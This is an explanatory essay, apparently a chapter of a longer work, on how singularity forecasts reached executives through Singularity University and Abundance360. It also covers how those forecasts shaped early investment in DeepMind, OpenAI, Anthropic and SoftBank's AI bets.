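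With about three years to go, the first forecast looks far better than it did when he made it, and better than most of his critics' forecasts. In June 2008 the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the singularity. According to Geraci, most of its contributors agreed that a computer could in principle equal the human brain, but almost all of them thought this was centuries away at the earliest. AI systems now write much of the software at the companies that develop them, and often finish work that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. They are less reliable on open-ended tasks where nobody can quickly check the answer.

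Kurzweil meant "everything" broadly, however. In 2001 his account of human-level ability included creativity, responding properly to emotion and "physically moving through the world". Software that matched people at most desk work by 2029 would be an extraordinary success for him as a forecaster, but it would still fall short of his forecast unless robots also caught up quickly.

Even if he was right about the date, he could have been wrong about the cause. He thought the "most compelling" route to intelligent software was to copy the brain's design, eventually by sending billions of robots the size of blood cells through its capillaries to scan it from the inside. He expected such robots to be feasible by 2030. The systems that have done so well came mainly from training large neural networks and having them read, a route he mentioned more briefly. He also expected computers to learn to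 read in the 2010s and then work through the world's literature, which was only slightly early.

The 2045 forecast depends much more on those tiny robots, because they were supposed to connect human brains to machine intelligence. Recent progress in AI has not brought them noticeably closer, unless AI itself invents them. It is also unclear what would count as fulfilling the forecast, since nobody knows how to measure a billionfold increase in a person's intelligence. *Reinventing humanity* (Kurzweil, 2006) defines the singularity as a period of change so fast that it irreversibly alters human existence, but read loosely, that definition could also fit several past periods.

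The period Vinge predicted runs until 2030, but the deadline for an older prediction has passed. The American historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal output was doubling, and in 1909 he extended his "Law of Acceleration" to human thought. Fisher and Severini recount that he expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

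## Executive courses and invitation-only conferences

Singularity University is an unaccredited business, despite its name. It charged people who ran companies and government departments for week-long courses that presented the arguments in Kurzweil's books.

### A week in Mountain View

Singularity University's main course, the Executive Program, began in 2009. It now costs $15,900 for five days at a hotel in Mountain View, California, excluding travel and accommodation. According to the university's *The Singularity Executive Program*, each cohort has at most 120 places, and the course suits senior executives, founders and policymakers. An early report, KQED's *Cutting Edge Technology Taught at Singular University*, put the fee at $12,000. The fee rose to about $14,000 in 2017 and $14,500 by late 2019, when Bloomberg published *Silicon Valley's Singularity University Is Cutting Staff, CEO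 Exits*.

According to Singularity University's *Example Cohort*, which describes the November 2024 course, 21 per cent of participants came from finance, 18 per cent from consumer businesses, 16 per cent from manufacturing, and 13 per cent each from technology and government. The same figures appear in its *April 2026 Cohort*, so they are probably a general average rather than a count of either group.

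Singularity University reviews applications for its October 2026 course as they arrive and gives successful applicants two weeks to confirm and pay, according to *The Singularity Exponential*. Participants receive some optional reading from the speakers shortly before the course.

On the first day, the technology writer Aaron Frank teaches participants to recognise exponential growth, which lecturers often illustrate by doubling a number thirty times. His session is billed as explaining why leaders who think linearly miss threats and opportunities until it is too late. Kellie Nuttall then explains how AI works and how to deploy it "with confidence". Nuttall is an executive director of Future Secure AI, a company that builds AI co-workers, so she has a commercial interest in what her students decide.

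Much of the week is practical. In an exercise called the Futures Wheel, participants take a trend and map its consequences, then the consequences of those. In a simulation run by Sharron McPherson, a former Wall Street banker, each team makes an important decision and then learns that the critical assumption behind it has failed. Other sessions cover food, energy, finance and self-driving cars, and participants tour a robotics laboratory. Only one of the 25 listed sessions, "Transcending Human Biology", deals with the transhumanist programme of longer lifespans and merging minds with machines.

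On the last day, participants work on "The Monday Problem", turning the week's ideas into things they can do back at work. By then, the head of strategy should have a method for judging which jobs at the bank are vulnerable to AI and redesigning them to pair a person with a machine. Another session gives her a way to find where the bank's staffing and governance are "stalling transformation". None of the published descriptions mentions deciding against using AI, though the session on self-driving cars is billed as cutting through hype.

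### How much time alignment risk received

The November 2024 timetable lists a little under 38 hours of sessions, excluding meals, optional sessions and a late-night discussion. Sessions with AI or machine intelligence in the title filled just under eight of those hours, counting from the start of each session to the start of the next. None of their titles mentioned alignment, safety or control.

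Three sessions came closest. Nestor Maslej, who led Stanford University's annual AI Index, lectured on AI policy for about an hour. Participants spent nearly two hours on an "Ethics Negotiation". Alix Rübsaam, the institution's vice-president of research, ran a two-hour workshop on building inclusive systems for automated decisions.

By 2026 Rübsaam's workshop had a new title, "Aligning Intention with Implementation and Outcomes". Participants build an AI and then diagnose the gap between what they intended and what they made, which is a small version of the alignment problem. But Singularity University's *The Future of AI*, which advertises a separate three-day course, describes a very similar exercise for finding algorithmic bias and unintended consequences. A bank that finds bias in its lending software can switch the software off and fix it, so an executive could do well in the workshop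 without ever considering a system that nobody can correct.

The spring 2026 course did include a session on AI safety and ethics. In June, Singularity University's course page, *The Singularity Executive Program*, listed 23 sessions, including one by Nell Watson, an engineer and writer on AI ethics, about keeping human oversight as AI systems "grow more powerful and autonomous". If the session lasted about an hour, like most of the 2024 lectures, it took up roughly 3 per cent of the week. The list for the autumn course has no equivalent session.

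Session titles probably understate somewhat the time spent on loss of control. In 2024, Neil Jacobstein had up to ninety minutes to cover AI's "acceleration, applications, implications", and he may have spent some of it on that subject. Even so, a participant who wanted to understand why Yudkowsky or Bostrom was worried would have learned more from a weekend reading *Superintelligence*.

### From a NASA site to a hotel

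Diamandis had spent most of his career on space travel. As a graduate student he co-founded an eight-week summer school for students of space, and in 1996 he launched the XPrize, which offered $10 million for a private spacecraft. Friend's *New Yorker* profile of Diamandis, *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025), reports that he read *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005 and resolved to stop "all this linear shit in the space business". Scientific American's *Singularity University*, published the week the university launched in February 2009, also traces the university to that book.

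Larry Page, Peter Thiel and Elon Musk were among the early funders and supporters. Classes took place at NASA's research park in Mountain View, and Google eventually gave about $1.5 million a year. Only a few years earlier, Rees had placed Kurzweil at or beyond the visionary fringe. The NASA location and Google's funding probably made cautious companies more willing to pay for his ideas.

Alongside the executive course, the institution ran a ten-week summer programme on using technology to address global problems, which was free to students for a time. In 2013 the institution changed from a non-profit to a benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. Google stopped supporting the summer programme in 2017.

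In February 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* published an investigation that described past allegations of sexual misconduct, theft and discrimination, and linked 14 job losses to Google's decision. In *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018), the chief executive replied that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organisation and that outside audits had confirmed its employment practices. He also disputed the order of events, writing that Singularity University had decided to suspend and redesign the summer programme months before Google acted, and that the 14 employees had no work during the redesign. If he was right, losing the grant did not cause the job losses. He acknowledged that Google had reduced its funding for the summer programme, which had made the institution well known, but wrote that Google had reaffirmed its support for another programme.

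Nail left in November 2019. The company planned more cuts, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that about 60 people would lose their jobs. Many of them heard the news at a summit in Athens. By then the summer programme had become a start-up course costing $30,000, and the executive chairman wanted more individual and corporate members.

In 2026 Singularity University offers the Executive Program, custom courses for organisations and a three-day course on biotechnology. Its introduction to the business, *Education for exponential times*, still starts from Kurzweil's claim of 20,000 years of technological change in a century, and adds that he "did the math". Executives who have no time to check Kurzweil's assumptions are asked to replan their companies around them.

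Depending on fees also gives course organizers an incentive to teach what helps companies compete. Few companies would pay to hear that they and their competitors should all slow down.

### Franchises and a management book

Singularity University also licensed its name. Its Dutch alumni became the first regional partner in 2016, according to the World Economic Forum's *SingularityU Netherlands*. Approved partners may hold national summits and teach short leadership courses, and Singularity University's *A global ecosystem of futuremakers* also reports 51 active local chapters. Laila Pawlak, who ran the Danish partner, described the subject as something companies "need to know, learn and act upon". The business school INSEAD agreed to develop a series of executive courses with Singularity University, beginning with AI and machine learning. Such partners could bring the message to managers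 who would not travel to California, and the INSEAD courses would carry a respected school's name.

Salim Ismail, Singularity University's first executive director, wrote *Exponential Organizations* (2014) with Michael Malone and Yuri van Geest. They define an exponential organisation as one whose output or impact is at least ten times that of its peers because its new ways of organising exploit fast-improving technology. Such a company starts with a "massive transformative purpose", an ambition big enough to attract people from outside. It avoids owning or employing much by hiring staff when it needs them, drawing on crowds and algorithms, and using other people's assets, as Airbnb uses other people's homes.

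Kurzweil's law was about computing. The book applied it to companies, which is a much weaker claim because the evidence consists largely of companies that were already doing well when the book came out. Showing that the methods caused the growth would also require looking at companies that used them and failed. One of the book's own examples, the invention company Quirky, soon became such a case when it filed for bankruptcy in 2015. The advice is also about how to organise a firm, so a manager could adopt all of it without having an opinion about AGI.

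The book's vocabulary is still in use. Members of Abundance360, Diamandis's programme for entrepreneurs and investors, use special AI tools to write their own "massive transformative purpose". Ismail appeared at the programme's 2026 summit as the founder of OpenExO, a company named after the book's idea.

### Abundance360 and its host

Diamandis started Abundance360 in 2013 after growing frustrated with Singularity University. Friend writes that the two were so similar that Singularity "was all but forced" to buy Abundance360, which is now Singularity's most exclusive programme. Membership costs $11,000 a year for remote members and $25,000 for those who attend in person. A $50,000 tier, which has a waiting list, includes an eight-hour closed session with Diamandis. Abundance360's *Abundance Summit* (2025), a press release, describes the audience as leaders of companies worth between $10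 million and $10 billion.

Abundance360's *Abundance Summit 2026* gives the theme of the March 2026 summit as "the rise of superintelligence & humanoid robots". Singularity University's *2026 Abundance Summit* lists 24 recorded sessions. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Kevin Weil of OpenAI spoke. Members could attend a workshop called "Your First AI Employee, Not Your Assistant" and hear from four robot makers. Judging by the titles, no session was about AI safety.

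Singularity University advertised a "Great AI Debate" at an earlier summit with the question, "Are you a skeptic, or an accelerationist?" Neither answer fits someone who expects AI to become extremely powerful and fears that nobody will control it. Members did hear that fear at the 2024 summit, where Musk put the chance that AI would end humanity at 10 or 20 per cent, though he said the good outcome was more likely. A member could take this as a reason to support safety research or to invest in AI.

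Diamandis prepares his audience for the second reading. He told Friend that he dances on stage because there must be "an emotional carrier wave to make the data meaningful". In 2025 he interviewed an avatar of himself that had supposedly returned from 2082. The avatar said that the singularity had come on schedule and that AI had essentially ended material scarcity. Diamandis told members that AI and longevity were the two biggest opportunities to create wealth. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic and is not a physician, speculated, with caveats, that AI could double the human lifespan in five to ten years. Diamandis soon began repeating this as confirmation that longer lives were near.

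Abundance360 appeals to fear as well as hope. Joe Polish, a marketer who helped launch it, told Friend that the host's confidence comforts members, but that they really come out of "scarcity and fear of missing out". They worry that AI or robotics will leave them behind. This is the race argument from the previous section, applied to one person's business. A member with this fear has a reason to invest quickly even if she doubts Kurzweil's dates.

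The hosts also invest in the field. Diamandis is a partner in venture funds for AI and biotechnology, and Dave Blundin, his partner in an AI fund, helped him interview Schmidt at the 2026 summit. Diamandis calls himself "a walking conflict of interest" but says he discloses his stakes. He held his beliefs before he made the investments, so the beliefs may well have led to them. Still, members hear about AI's prospects from someone who gains if they invest.

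Diamandis charges $250,000 for a speech abroad, and some of his foreign audiences control very large sums. He has served on the board of the FII Institute, the foundation behind Saudi Arabia's annual investment conference in Riyadh. At the October 2024 conference he interviewed Musk by video. Musk told the audience that AI would most likely be great but had a 10 to 20 per cent chance of going bad. Gulf governments were already spending heavily on AI to reduce their dependence on oil, and there is no public evidence that Diamandis's appearances changed any of their investments.

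Diamandis might have had more direct power. He told Friend that Thiel and Musk asked him during the first Trump administration whether he would like to run NASA. His answer was "colorfully and vehemently negative" because he thought the agency was too bureaucratic. The question shows he was close to people with influence over appointments, but after he refused, his own influence was mainly over those who came to hear him.

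### Governments in the classroom

The Dominican Republic is the best-documented case of Singularity University's network helping a government act. President Luis Abinader launched a national AI strategy in October 2023. Singularity University reports that its Santo Domingo chapter worked with the government on the strategy and that the final plan included the chapter's contributions. It also reports that Jean García Periche, who attended Singularity University in 2018, directed the strategy's implementation and held an "Exponential Breakfast" with chapter members to discuss next steps.

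Other records confirm part of this. They show that García Periche, an alumnus of Singularity University, helped with a national policy. The *Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial de la República Dominicana* (2023), published by OGTIC, the government's technology office, lists him in its credits as president of GENIA Latinoamérica, an AI organisation, and as a consultant to a regional development bank. He also spoke about the country's regional role at the strategy's launch, according to EnSegundos' *Presidente Luis Abinader lanza la Estrategia Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023).

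It is much harder to find Singularity University's ideas in the policy. OECD's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (ENIA)* (2026) summarises its aims as talent, infrastructure, innovation, regional cooperation and ethical governance. A case study by the International Science Council (2025) describes the training that followed, which comprised teaching modules for schools, training for teachers, a bachelor's degree in data science and two master's degrees in AI. A ministry unfamiliar with Kurzweil could have chosen all of these, and dozens of governments had already published AI strategies with similar headings. The chapter has not identified which passages of the strategy it contributed. García Periche encountered Singularity University's ideas before he acted on AI policy, but nothing shows that the Dominican strategy would have been different if he had spent 2018 elsewhere.

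There is less evidence about armed forces. KQED found "Defense Department top brass" in a class of about 80, along with hackers and executives from large companies. The report does not name the officers, and there is no public account of what they did afterwards. Ideas could also pass from the Pentagon to the students. Bryce Goodman, who lectured to executives on machine intelligence in November 2024, had been chief strategist of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and had helped write its guidance on responsible AI. The executives' contact with him is not evidence that futurists influenced the military.

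Singularity University's *What our Alumni have to say* also includes endorsements from public officials. One UNICEF employee compared the university to "the Disneyland of science and technology". Gavin Newsom, then California's lieutenant governor, praised it for bringing together people who want to make a positive impact. As governor a decade or so later, he vetoed one bill on the safety of advanced AI in 2024 and signed another in 2025, and his endorsement would not have helped predict either decision.

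### Two hundred thousand leaders

Singularity University says it has "welcomed" more than 200,000 leaders from over 100 countries since 2008, while its help site says it has "inspired" them. Neither word means that they took a course. It claims more than 350,000 "program alumni" in one place but puts the number at more than 15,000 in another.

Most of the 200,000 people Singularity University counts must have had lighter contact than an Executive Program, such as a national summit, a company workshop, a chapter meeting or an online talk. At 120 people per cohort, teaching 200,000 people would have taken nearly 100 Executive Programs every year since 2009, and the institution now runs about two a year. Its chapters have also taught people who were not leaders in any ordinary sense, including 12 high-school students at a robotics workshop in Arkansas. Singularity University does not explain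 whom it counts or whether someone who attends three summits counts three times.

Even 15,000 people would fill 125 cohorts, or more than seven a year. The course may have run more often in the past, and the total may include custom courses, although the Executive Program's page attributes all 15,000 to that course. If the figure is right and government's 13 per cent share has been steady, about 2,000 people from government have spent a week hearing that AI will grow exponentially. A policy network of that size could matter a good deal, but nobody outside the company has published a check of the total, and the company has not said how senior the government participants were.

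### Did anyone decide differently?

The institution reports that more than 92 per cent of attendees felt the course had a positive effect on their development, and more than 80 per cent could apply what they learned. It has used the same percentages for the cohorts of November 2024, April 2026 and October 2026. Elsewhere, it gives 92 per cent as the share of alumni who recommend the course, which is a different measure. It gives no sample size, response rate or date for any of these results. Satisfied customers are also more likely to answer a survey, and attendees whose employers have just spent $15,900 have a reason to say the week was useful.

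More than 70 per cent said their favourite part was meeting and working with the other participants, which is probably the most informative of these figures. Many may have gained customers, partners and friends from the week without changing their views about AI.

A few testimonials describe a specific decision. Plinio Targa, who ran a Brazilian company that makes a sensor for pressure inside the skull, took part in Singularity University's start-up programme. He recalls that he would once have sold a few devices for about $7,000 each. After the programme, he planned to make the sensor cheaply available and charge hospitals a yearly subscription of 24,000 reals, less than the cost of one operation to drill into a patient's skull. This change fits the teaching about abundance. But Targa was speaking in the institution's own publicity, many software companies had moved to subscriptions without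 futurist influence, and the decision was not about advanced AI.

Selection effects make all such accounts hard to interpret. Singularity University advertises its course to leaders "who know the future won't be an extension of the past", so applicants have largely accepted its main premise already. If a survey found that alumni were more excited about AI than other executives, it would not show that the course caused the difference.

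Nobody appears to have published a controlled study of either Singularity University or Abundance360, though one would not be especially difficult to run. When a course had more suitable applicants than places, the organisers could choose among them by lottery. A year later, researchers could compare the applicants who got places with those who did not, looking at their spending on AI, their forecasts and the safeguards they had put in place. They could also ask both groups how likely they thought it was that people would lose control of an advanced system, a question missing from all the published survey results.

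Executive courses could make attendees either less or more receptive to warnings about advanced AI. Executives who spend a week on AI's uses may come to see its dangers as bias and job losses, problems that good managers can handle. But they have also learned to expect machines to improve much faster than intuition suggests, which is the premise safety-focused communities need them to accept.

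## Investors and the founding of AI companies

Executives who took a futurist's course rarely left a record of what they did differently afterward. Investors leave better evidence because companies often announce who funded them, how much and when. A lawsuit between two founders of OpenAI has also made many of their early emails public. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all took early money from people who already knew about the idea of superhuman machines. It is easier to judge whether that idea influenced the first few million dollars of funding than whether it influenced the tens of billions that followed.

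### DeepMind and the Singularity Summit

In August 2010 Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former computer game designer, spoke about building AGI at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. He wanted to copy how the brain processes information, but not its wiring. His opening slide showed the logo of DeepMind, a company that nobody had mentioned in public before and that he did not officially found until November. Shane Legg, one of his co-founders, also spoke there. In *DeepMind and Google*, Hodson calls the lecture an "alibi". Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, who funded the event.

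Demis Hassabis talked to Peter Thiel about chess, which he knew Thiel loved. He told Thiel that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, even though the two pieces are worth the same. Thiel agreed to meet DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the next day. Business Insider, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Thiel eventually invested about $2.25 million. Hodson reports roughly the same sum, £1.4 million, out of £2 million that DeepMind raised.

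A year earlier, at the 2009 Summit, Thiel had said that his biggest fear was that the singularity would take too long to arrive, rather than a robot uprising, because the world needed new technology to ward off economic decline. He therefore held this belief before he invested in the company. He met the company through the movement's conference and supplied 70 per cent of its initial funding.

Thiel's later decisions fit the belief less well. A *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a history of the company, recounts that he was comfortable investing in 2010 partly because the bet was contrarian, and that by late 2012 he had given up on further investment because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. He acted more like an investor who wants to be early than someone who mainly wants to speed up the singularity. The latter would have had more reason to invest as the field advanced.

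Thiel could invest in DeepMind without thinking AGI was likely. Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million, and Hodson reports that Thiel and the other early investors made a 5,000 per cent return, or about 51 times their money. At that payoff, an investor who makes many such bets breaks even if one in 51 succeeds. Thiel only had to find AGI less absurd than other investors did, and he had been funding a conference where people took it seriously.

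According to Hodson's unnamed source, Google and DeepMind signed an agreement that gave an ethics board control of any AGI the company built. An ordinary software purchase would not need such a clause, so it is stronger evidence of conviction about AGI than other parts of the sale. Accounts differ on why Hassabis sold. The review says he sold because he was short of funds, while Hodson writes that he had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games.

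### Kurzweil and Page at Google

Google hired Ray Kurzweil in December 2012 as a director of engineering, to work on machine learning and language. Kurzweil said he had asked Google co-founder Larry Page to invest in a company based on his latest book, and that Page persuaded him to do the work inside Google instead.

Kurzweil's job at Google gave his forecasts some of the company's respectability, but it is weak evidence that the forecasts changed what Google did. Page's father had studied neural networks in the 1960s, and according to Hodson, Page said early in his career that he had built Google solely to found an AI company. Google had also begun a large neural-network project in 2011. Page probably hired Kurzweil because he already agreed with him. Other Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017.

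### Why Musk paid for OpenAI

Elon Musk told a jury in Oakland in April 2026: "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'." *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) defines the term as someone who favours humans over future digital life-forms. Musk also testified that he had asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. In Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026), Musk recalls Page answering that this would be fine as long as the AI survived. The view was not new, since the roboticist Hans Moravec had described machines as humanity's children and heirs in the 1980s. But this is Musk's account of a private conversation, and he gave it while seeking more than $150 billion in damages.

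The dates do not fit Musk's story neatly. Rivlin (2025) dates his argument with Page to the summer of 2015, and *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places Page at Musk's three-day birthday party that July. The plan for a new laboratory already existed by then. In a message of 25 May 2015 in the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". On 24 June he proposed a laboratory to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied that night, "Agree on all."

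If Musk and Page quarrelled at the party, Musk had already agreed to the plan when Page insulted him. They may also have argued earlier, and the quarrel may have made Musk more generous.

Altman's email resembles Vinge's argument about competition, except that Altman proposed to join the race himself. Altman and Musk were also both familiar with the safety argument by this time. Musk had recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in August 2014. In February 2015 Altman praised the same book on his blog and wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

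Musk's private emails show that he took the danger of AI seriously when he had no audience to impress. The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes a November 2015 email in which he offered to take time away from SpaceX and Tesla. He wrote that if he really believed AI was potentially the biggest near-term existential threat, "then action should follow belief". He suggested calling the laboratory Freemind to contrast it with DeepMind, which he saw as wanting one ring to rule them all.

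OpenAI's founders also used the idea of an intelligence explosion to decide how open the laboratory should be. In January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, a correspondent warned Musk that publishing AI research openly might be dangerous and sent him an essay on the subject. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, summarised the essay's argument that if AI improves very suddenly, and a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then open publication helps any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. Sutskever concluded, and Musk agreed, that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, though sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime.

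Musk gave far less than he had promised. He had insisted on announcing a $1 billion commitment because he thought the $100 million under discussion would sound hopeless beside Google's spending. He told his colleagues he would cover whatever others did not provide. OpenAI (2024) says the non-profit raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors, together roughly a seventh of the billion.

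By 2017 OpenAI's founders were fighting over control. Co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that the company structure they were negotiating could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They pointed out that he feared a dictatorship by Hassabis but was asking for the power to create one himself. Musk stopped his quarterly donations of $5 million that August and left in 2018. Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* (2026) treats the trial evidence as confirming public fears that money, power and personal rivalry drive these people more than ideals.

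This explains the founders' falling-out better than it explains why they started OpenAI. In 2015 there was no AGI to control and no revenue to divide, so anyone who wanted to control AGI first had to believe it could be built. Altman's testimony combined the two motives. He said the founders did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are" (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The court never had to choose between these accounts, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman*).

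### Anthropic's early backers

Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in early 2021. That May, Anthropic (2021) announced that it had raised $124 million from a group led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn had become worried about AI after reading Yudkowsky, and he spoke at the last two Singularity Summits. He had also bought about 1 per cent of DeepMind in its later funding rounds. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds much of effective altruism, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google.

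In its next and much larger round, in April 2022, Anthropic raised $580 million from a group led by Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then the best-known effective altruist in business. About $500 million came from Bankman-Fried's companies. His colleagues Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh also invested, as did Tallinn. Anthropic had around 40 employees and no product for sale. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of defrauding its customers.

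Nearly all the named investors in Anthropic's second funding round, and several in the first, belonged to the safety-focused communities or were close to them. The company said it would use the money to make large AI systems more reliable and easier to understand. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2021 that he expected to concentrate on research "in the immediate term", a priority that few ordinary venture capitalists welcome.

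Anthropic's early investors could also profit, because they were buying shares rather than making grants. FTX's bankruptcy administrators sold its Anthropic stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, so the same purchase would have paid off for an investor with no concern about human extinction. Such an investor might have backed Anthropic in 2021 because its founders had helped build GPT-3, then the most impressive language model available, but would probably have asked for a product sooner.

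### Masayoshi Son's singularity

Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has linked his spending to the singularity more plainly than any other large investor. In June 2016, he told shareholders that "the singularity is coming" and that AI would overtake human intelligence within the century (Fortune, 2016). SoftBank bought the British chip designer ARM that September for ¥3.3 trillion (about $31 billion). VentureBeat reports that Son then told journalists the singularity had inspired his investment strategy.

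Masayoshi Son also cited the singularity as his reason for a planned $100 billion fund. In GamesBeat's *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son explains why a $100 billion fund isn’t enough*, he called the singularity such a great opportunity that even this much money would not be enough. He expected it within thirty years and admitted to being "a little bit crazy".

Son has said this to shareholders and journalists for a decade and has invested accordingly, so he probably believes it. But the connection between the singularity and the particular companies he bought is less clear. He had wanted ARM for more than ten years, and Fortune explained in 2016 that buying it would make SoftBank a major player in the "internet of things", the business of putting chips into household and industrial objects. His $100 billion Vision Fund also invested in food delivery and ride-hailing, which a believer in the singularity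 has no particular reason to buy. The fund lost $32 billion in the year to March 2023, after bad results from the Chinese AI company SenseTime and from GoTo, an Indonesian ride-hailing and shopping business (Fortune 2024).

SoftBank also tried to sell ARM to the chip maker Nvidia. The Shashi's *Buying Britain's ARM* calls the outcome ironic, because the sale fell through and ARM's value then roughly tripled in the AI boom. In 2024 SoftBank told shareholders that ARM had returned ten times its investment, and recalled that critics had thought the price excessive. Son's conviction may help explain why he paid a premium of about 40 per cent, but he still tried to sell the company he had called the centre of his strategy just before its value rose.

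Son's later investment in OpenAI fits the belief better. In SoftBank's 2025 letter, *It all began with a photo*, he calls OpenAI a cornerstone of the group's strategy for artificial superintelligence. Singh (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* that by November 2026 SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion for about 13 per cent of OpenAI and valued the stake at $99.6 billion. Yet the 2025 letter also cites ChatGPT's growth to 500 million weekly users in two and a half years, which could have persuaded an investor who had never heard of Kurzweil.

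### How expectations become investments

Jeffrey based her interviews with transhumanists, engineers and scientists on the sociology of expectations, which studies how forecasts affect the present rather than whether they come true. She looked for patterns in the answers instead of testing a hypothesis.

Jeffrey concludes that speculative visions have material effects, including on research priorities and funding. Her method suits studying how a vision enters a decision, but it cannot measure how much money moved as a result. Transhumanists are also more likely than other people to explain an investment in transhumanist terms.

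Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI keeps attracting money because its purpose is vague. Everyone can see when a technology with a narrow purpose, such as insulin, fails, but the promoters of a vaguer technology can respond to disappointment by changing what they promise. People disagree about what AGI is, what it will be used for, when it will come and what it will be worth, so each investor can imagine the future they prefer. He adds that venture capitalists speculate ethically as well as financially. By backing companies that claim to protect humanity's future, they can present a risky investment as a duty.

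In 2018, Rivlin writes, Altman called the investor Reid Hoffman in a panic and said that OpenAI's people knew what they wanted to do and why, "but we had no idea how". They had been training AI on video games and had spent a lot of time on a robotic hand that could solve a Rubik's Cube. A company with a narrower aim might have closed, but OpenAI kept going because its aim did not depend on any one project, and it went on to build ChatGPT.

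The deep-hype account doesn't explain that success. Vague promises can sustain funding for a worthless project or for research that eventually finds something, and outsiders can't tell which while the work continues. The account also fits the investors of 2015 better than those of 2026, who can check what a product can do, how many people use it and what they pay.

### The claim that warnings started the race

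In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else. Yudkowsky was by then the best-known opponent of building AGI. Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind get funding when AGI was far outside respectable opinion, and played a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Gregory claims more generally, in *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence*, that the people most worried about AI safety became the ones accelerating toward AGI.

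Warnings about advanced AI could have encouraged people to found AI companies in several ways. Ambitious people who heard that a machine could take over the world also learned how powerful it would be. The warnings also brought believers together, which gave founders a chance to meet billionaires. And anyone who thinks that AGI is dangerous and inevitable has a reason to build it before somebody less careful does. Once one worried founder has started, other worried founders also have a rival to fear.

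The emails are good evidence of this last effect. On the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff enormous counter-offers, and asked Musk for permission to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its chance of building what he called a deep mind would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, and he wanted OpenAI to work with more urgency. In July 2023, after years of warning about AI, he launched another competitor, xAI.

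Altman's claim about DeepMind holds up, because Yudkowsky helped start the Summit where Hassabis met Thiel. The claim about OpenAI is harder to confirm. Altman did not mention Yudkowsky in his emails to Musk in May and June 2015, and he and Musk could both have got their fears about AI from Bostrom.

Some members of the safety-focused communities reply that the founders accepted the premise and ignored the advice. Yudkowsky had argued that nobody should build such a machine before knowing how to make it safe, and he never recommended a second laboratory to compete with the first. He has blamed Musk's launch of OpenAI for wrecking an early spirit of cooperation among the people working on AGI. This is a fair defence of his intentions, but an adviser who tells people that a technology will decide the fate of the world should expect some of them to want it.

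Others reply that AGI was coming anyway and that the world is better off if the founders of the leading companies worry about it. They suggest that without DeepMind and OpenAI, financial firms or technology companies that had never considered the danger might have led the field. This may be true, but any founder can make the same argument for their own company, and Altman made nearly the same one to Musk in May 2015. If five competing founders each believe they are the most careful, at least four of them are wrong, and all five of their companies are still racing to build AGI.

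Effective altruists disagree about their movement's support for OpenAI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, pledged $30 million to the company in 2017, hoping to influence how it handled safety. Some now think the movement should have opposed OpenAI. Others answer that OpenAI had already broken the old habits of cooperation, so opposing it by then would have changed little.

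### What would have happened without the believers

The case that beliefs about advanced AI influenced an investment is strongest where the investor had little other basis for the decision. The table lists five investments and what the investor could already see at the time of each.

| Investment | Sum | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| Thiel in DeepMind, 2010 | About $2.25 million | A research plan |
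| Musk's donations to OpenAI, from 2015 | Under $45 million | Neural networks that recognised images and played simple video games |
| Tallinn's group in Anthropic, 2021 | $124 million | GPT-3 and the scaling results |
| Bankman-Fried's group in Anthropic, 2022 | $580 million | The same, and a year of Anthropic's research |
| SoftBank in OpenAI, to November 2026 | $64.6 billion | ChatGPT and hundreds of millions of users |

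SoftBank's investment is nearly 29,000 times Thiel's. The scaling results in the third row help explain how such large investments became possible. In 2020 OpenAI researchers, some of whom later started Anthropic, found that a language model's error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as its makers use more computing. A tenfold increase in computing cut the error by roughly a tenth. Investors who had previously had to trust that more computing would help could now estimate how much better the next model would predict text, though not how much anyone would pay for it.

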